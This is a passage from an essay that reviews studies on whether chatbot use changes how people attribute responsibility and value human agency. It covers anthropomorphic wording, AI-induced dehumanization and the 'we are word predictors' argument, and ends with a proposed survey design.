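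They also report that the agent wording led students, especially experienced ones, to hold the company less responsible. I wouldn't rely on this result. The company's average responsibility rating was slightly higher in the agent version, at 72 compared with 69. The statistics for the wording and for its interaction with experience also have opposite signs, which would normally mean that the effect shrinks or reverses as experience grows. "Experienced" is also relative, since students' average rating of their own experience was 20 out of 100 and the most common was 0.

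A simpler result from the same data bears more directly on Roy's thesis. The quarter of students with the least AI experience gave the AI an average responsibility rating of 60, and the quarter with the most gave it 34. Experience had no relation to how responsible they held the company. This is only a correlation among students, but it doesn't fit Roy's thesis, which would lead us to expect frequent chatbot users to hold everyone less responsible.

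A larger experiment found that wording had little effect. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 815 people in the United States. Most of them read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Some versions used humanlike terms, such as "how they think", and others used mechanical ones, such as "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by their responsibility for various harms, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours.

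The humanlike wording made no substantial difference to these rankings, or to views on whether humans might lose control of AI. A separate group's views did shift after they read articles warning of AI's dangers, so the survey could detect a change. The results of the two experiments may both be correct, because Petersen and Almor reworded the story of the accident, while Hou and colleagues reworded background reading and then asked about other accidents.

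Both tested a single sitting, though, and Roy's claim is about what happens over years. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that repeated conversations with an AI designed to seek a relationship with its users raised belief that AI is really conscious by about 5 percentage points, while a single conversation had no significant effect. Believing that an AI is conscious is different from believing that nobody answers for what it says, but the result shows why a short experiment can't rule out a gradual change. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds grounds for concern about human agency but also calls for controlled, long-term research.

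### Does AI make people value human traits more?

*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes experiments by the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin that suggest a reaction in the other direction. In one, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about trees, then rated how essential 20 traits are to being human. Ten were traits that people see AI as largely sharing, such as using logic and language, and ten were traits they see as distinctively human, including holding beliefs, being moral and having relationships.

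People who had read about AI rated distinctively human traits as more essential, which Santoro and Monin call the "AI effect". They didn't rate logic or language as less essential, although the researchers had expected them to. In an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Santoro and Monin say they collected their data before most people had heard of ChatGPT, and they wonder whether regular users would still react this way.

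People who come to see holding beliefs as more central to being human are not moving toward the view that knowledge belongs to text. But the list of traits they rated included nothing like "answering for what one says", and a person could rate beliefs as essential without asking anyone to justify theirs.

In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) had 651 people read about one of three AI services: a therapy program that responds to subtle emotions, a program that diagnoses illnesses, or one that only summarises survey answers. Participants then rated people in general on statements such as that they would be "mechanical and cold, like a robot". On a seven-point scale, where higher scores mean seeing people as less human, the therapy group averaged 3.12, the diagnosis group 2.92 and the survey group 2.86.

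Their explanation is that people who see something like a human mind in a machine put humans and machines closer together, which raises their view of the machine and lowers their view of humans. In another experiment, 280 people read about AI that was either good or poor at handling emotions, and rated an average person on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a fully developed human). Those who had read about the emotionally skilled AI put the average person at 78, and the others at 83. After reading about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses, 65% of those who had read about the emotionally skilled AI chose an Amazon gift card over one from Costco, compared with 52% of the others.

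The effect depended on what the AI could do. Reading about the clever diagnosis program did not lower people's view of others. When Kim and McGill gave a robot abilities no human has, such as X-ray vision, the effect reversed: people who watched it dance saw others as slightly more human than did people who watched it do parkour. A chatbot that supplies a relapse rate might therefore not lower people's view of others, while one that also comforts the patient might.

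Kim and McGill cite research in which people want harsher punishment for those they dehumanise. Seeing people as more like machines could therefore lead someone to blame them more, rather than excuse them as they might excuse a machine. For example, a customer who sees a call-centre worker as a sort of robot may be quicker to complain about a wrong answer.

More recent evidence suggests that people still care whether a human wrote something. In *When AI Does the Work*, Milanova and Wang (2026) asked 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands to evaluate slogans for a public health campaign. All participants saw the same slogans, but those who were told that an AI had written them found the task less meaningful.

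Kim and McGill's results suggest erosion, at least of respect for people's minds. Santoro and Monin's results, and to a lesser extent Milanova and Wang's, suggest that people are coming to value human traits more. Both can happen at once, because someone may think beliefs and feelings matter more than ever and also see less of them in the people around her. None of the three studies covered who should be held responsible for a false claim.

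### "But so are we"

Vallor writes in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* that if she tells a large audience that ChatGPT is only generating expected patterns of language, someone will probably reply, quite seriously, "But so are we." In a longer version she gave Nautilus, audience members tell her that people are just predictive machines and so are "not really responsible for what we believe."

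Prominent scientists have expressed related views. Geoffrey Hinton has said that people understand language in much the same way as language models do. When Vallor challenged Yoshua Bengio about the term "superhuman AI", he asked whether she didn't think her brain was a machine. Neither remark is about responsibility. To draw a conclusion about responsibility from them, someone would have to argue that since chatbots predict words and aren't responsible for what they say, people aren't responsible either, because they also predict words.

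This argument works only if predicting words is why chatbots aren't responsible. Philosophers who deny that chatbots can stand behind a claim mostly give other reasons, such as that chatbots can't take on commitments or have nothing to lose. A person can take on commitments and has plenty to lose, however her brain produces sentences. If people are word predictors and are also responsible, then predicting words is compatible with responsibility. The premise that people are word predictors would therefore support holding chatbots responsible more than it would excuse humans.

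Vallor answers that people do much more than predict. They have experiences and can create new meanings, while machines "just recirculate the same patterns" with slight variations. The claim about machines is hard to reconcile with the new theorems that AI systems proved in 2026, but human responsibility doesn't depend on whether Vallor is right. On Hieronymi's account, the charity writer is answerable for believing the 12% because she settled the question for herself, and that remains true even if her brain works much as a machine does.

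It would matter more if we discovered that reasons never affect what people believe, and that people make up every justification afterwards. Vallor accuses chatbots of exactly this, and people sometimes do it too. If people always did it, there would be little point in asking them for reasons. But the charity writer would presumably take down the 12% figure if someone showed her the patient registry, and she might check the next figure because she remembered the embarrassment. Asking her for reasons has a point as long as it can have effects like these.

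Whether she also deserves blame is a harder question. Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether anyone deserves blame if physical causes determine everything people do. Saying that "the brain is a machine" mostly restates that problem, and the existence of language models doesn't make it harder.

The belief that people are just word predictors could still do harm even if the argument for it is bad, because people could use it as an excuse. Vallor's evidence that people hold this belief comes from remarks at her talks, which are easy to make. It would be stronger evidence if people acted on the belief. It is hard to imagine the writer telling the reader who skipped her appointment, "I only repeat patterns, like everyone else," and the reader would surely be furious to hear it.

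### Ghostwriters, encyclopedias and folk remedies

A sceptic can point out that people have long relied on other people's words. Politicians read out speeches by ghostwriters, schoolchildren copied from unsigned encyclopedia articles, and search engines made it pointless to memorise many facts. These changes affected how people write and learn, but voters still hold politicians responsible for the speeches they give, and readers still expect an encyclopedia's publisher to correct mistakes.

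One reply is that a person was always somewhere behind these words, and that chatbots also leave the user less to do. Centa Strahovnik and Strahovnik (2025), in *Talking and Thinking with AI*, describe the change from "Just Google it" to "Just ask ChatGPT" as a move from "distributed" to "delegated" cognition, in which the user also sees less of the debates and methods behind an answer. They grant that searching had limits too, since a professional-looking web page can mislead people.

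The reply is partly right, because ghostwriting shows only that the idea of a responsible speaker can survive when someone else chooses the words, not when there is no speaker. Proverbs, rumours and folk remedies are a better comparison. They have circulated for thousands of years without anyone having to answer for them, and people believed many of them. The same people still expected a witness to stand by her testimony, so the idea of a responsible speaker has already survived alongside much speech that nobody had to answer for.

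Text of this kind now reaches places where people expect a speaker, such as medical web pages and court filings. Judges have so far insisted on finding one. If they started treating an invented precedent like a rumour, as something regrettable that nobody in particular had said, sceptics would have to reconsider their doubt that the idea of human agency is changing.

### Telling a changed idea from changed habits

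Centa Strahovnik and Strahovnik use the term "epistemic identity" for a person's basic beliefs about knowledge, habits in forming beliefs, and values and standards. These parts can change separately. The charity writer's habits have changed if she stops opening studies. If the charity decides that figures from a well-tested model need no further check, its standards have changed, perhaps for good reason, just as accountants don't redo a calculator's sums. The idea of human agency itself has changed only if a figure turns out to be wrong and nobody sees why anyone should have to explain it.

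| After a wrong figure | Habits have changed | Standards have changed | The concept has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer, asked why she published it | Gives a poor reason and knows it is poor | Points to the model's test results | Doesn't see why anyone is asking her |
| The reader it misled | Blames the writer for not checking | Asks who approved the model | Treats it like bad weather |
| A heavy chatbot user who hears a colleague make a doubtful claim | Asks for reasons | Asks for reasons | Doesn't think to ask |

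Counting how often people check an AI's answers can't distinguish these possibilities, because the count could fall in all three cases. Researchers could instead tell people that the charity's figure was wrong and that a patient came to harm. Some would then read that the charity admits it should have checked, while others would read that nobody there knows where the figure came from and that the charity sees no need to find out. If heavy chatbot users minded the second reply less than other people did, that would be some evidence for Roy's thesis. The evidence would be much stronger if the researchers had randomly assigned people to use chatbots heavily or rarely for a year, since people who choose to use them a lot may differ in other ways.

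The experiment should also include a version in which the figure came from a colleague's notes rather than from AI. Roy argues that people's tolerance will spread from chatbots to human speakers, and this version would show whether it had.

Most existing surveys of blame would not detect the change even if it were happening. Hou and colleagues had participants rank three parties from most to least responsible, so participants could not answer that none of them was responsible. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, shares of fault had to add up to 100%. One mock juror who had given an AI 15% of the fault moved all of it to the company that deployed the AI once the AI was no longer an option. A survey that included "nobody" as an answer and was repeated every few years could show whether more people were choosing it. It would need to cover errors by humans as well as by AI.

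Studies of language could do something similar by applying Poudyal's rules to papers about calculators or search engines from earlier decades, to see whether those papers stated more clearly who had to do what. If they also left out who was responsible for a fifth of the duties they described, the vagueness in the AI papers would be an old academic habit.
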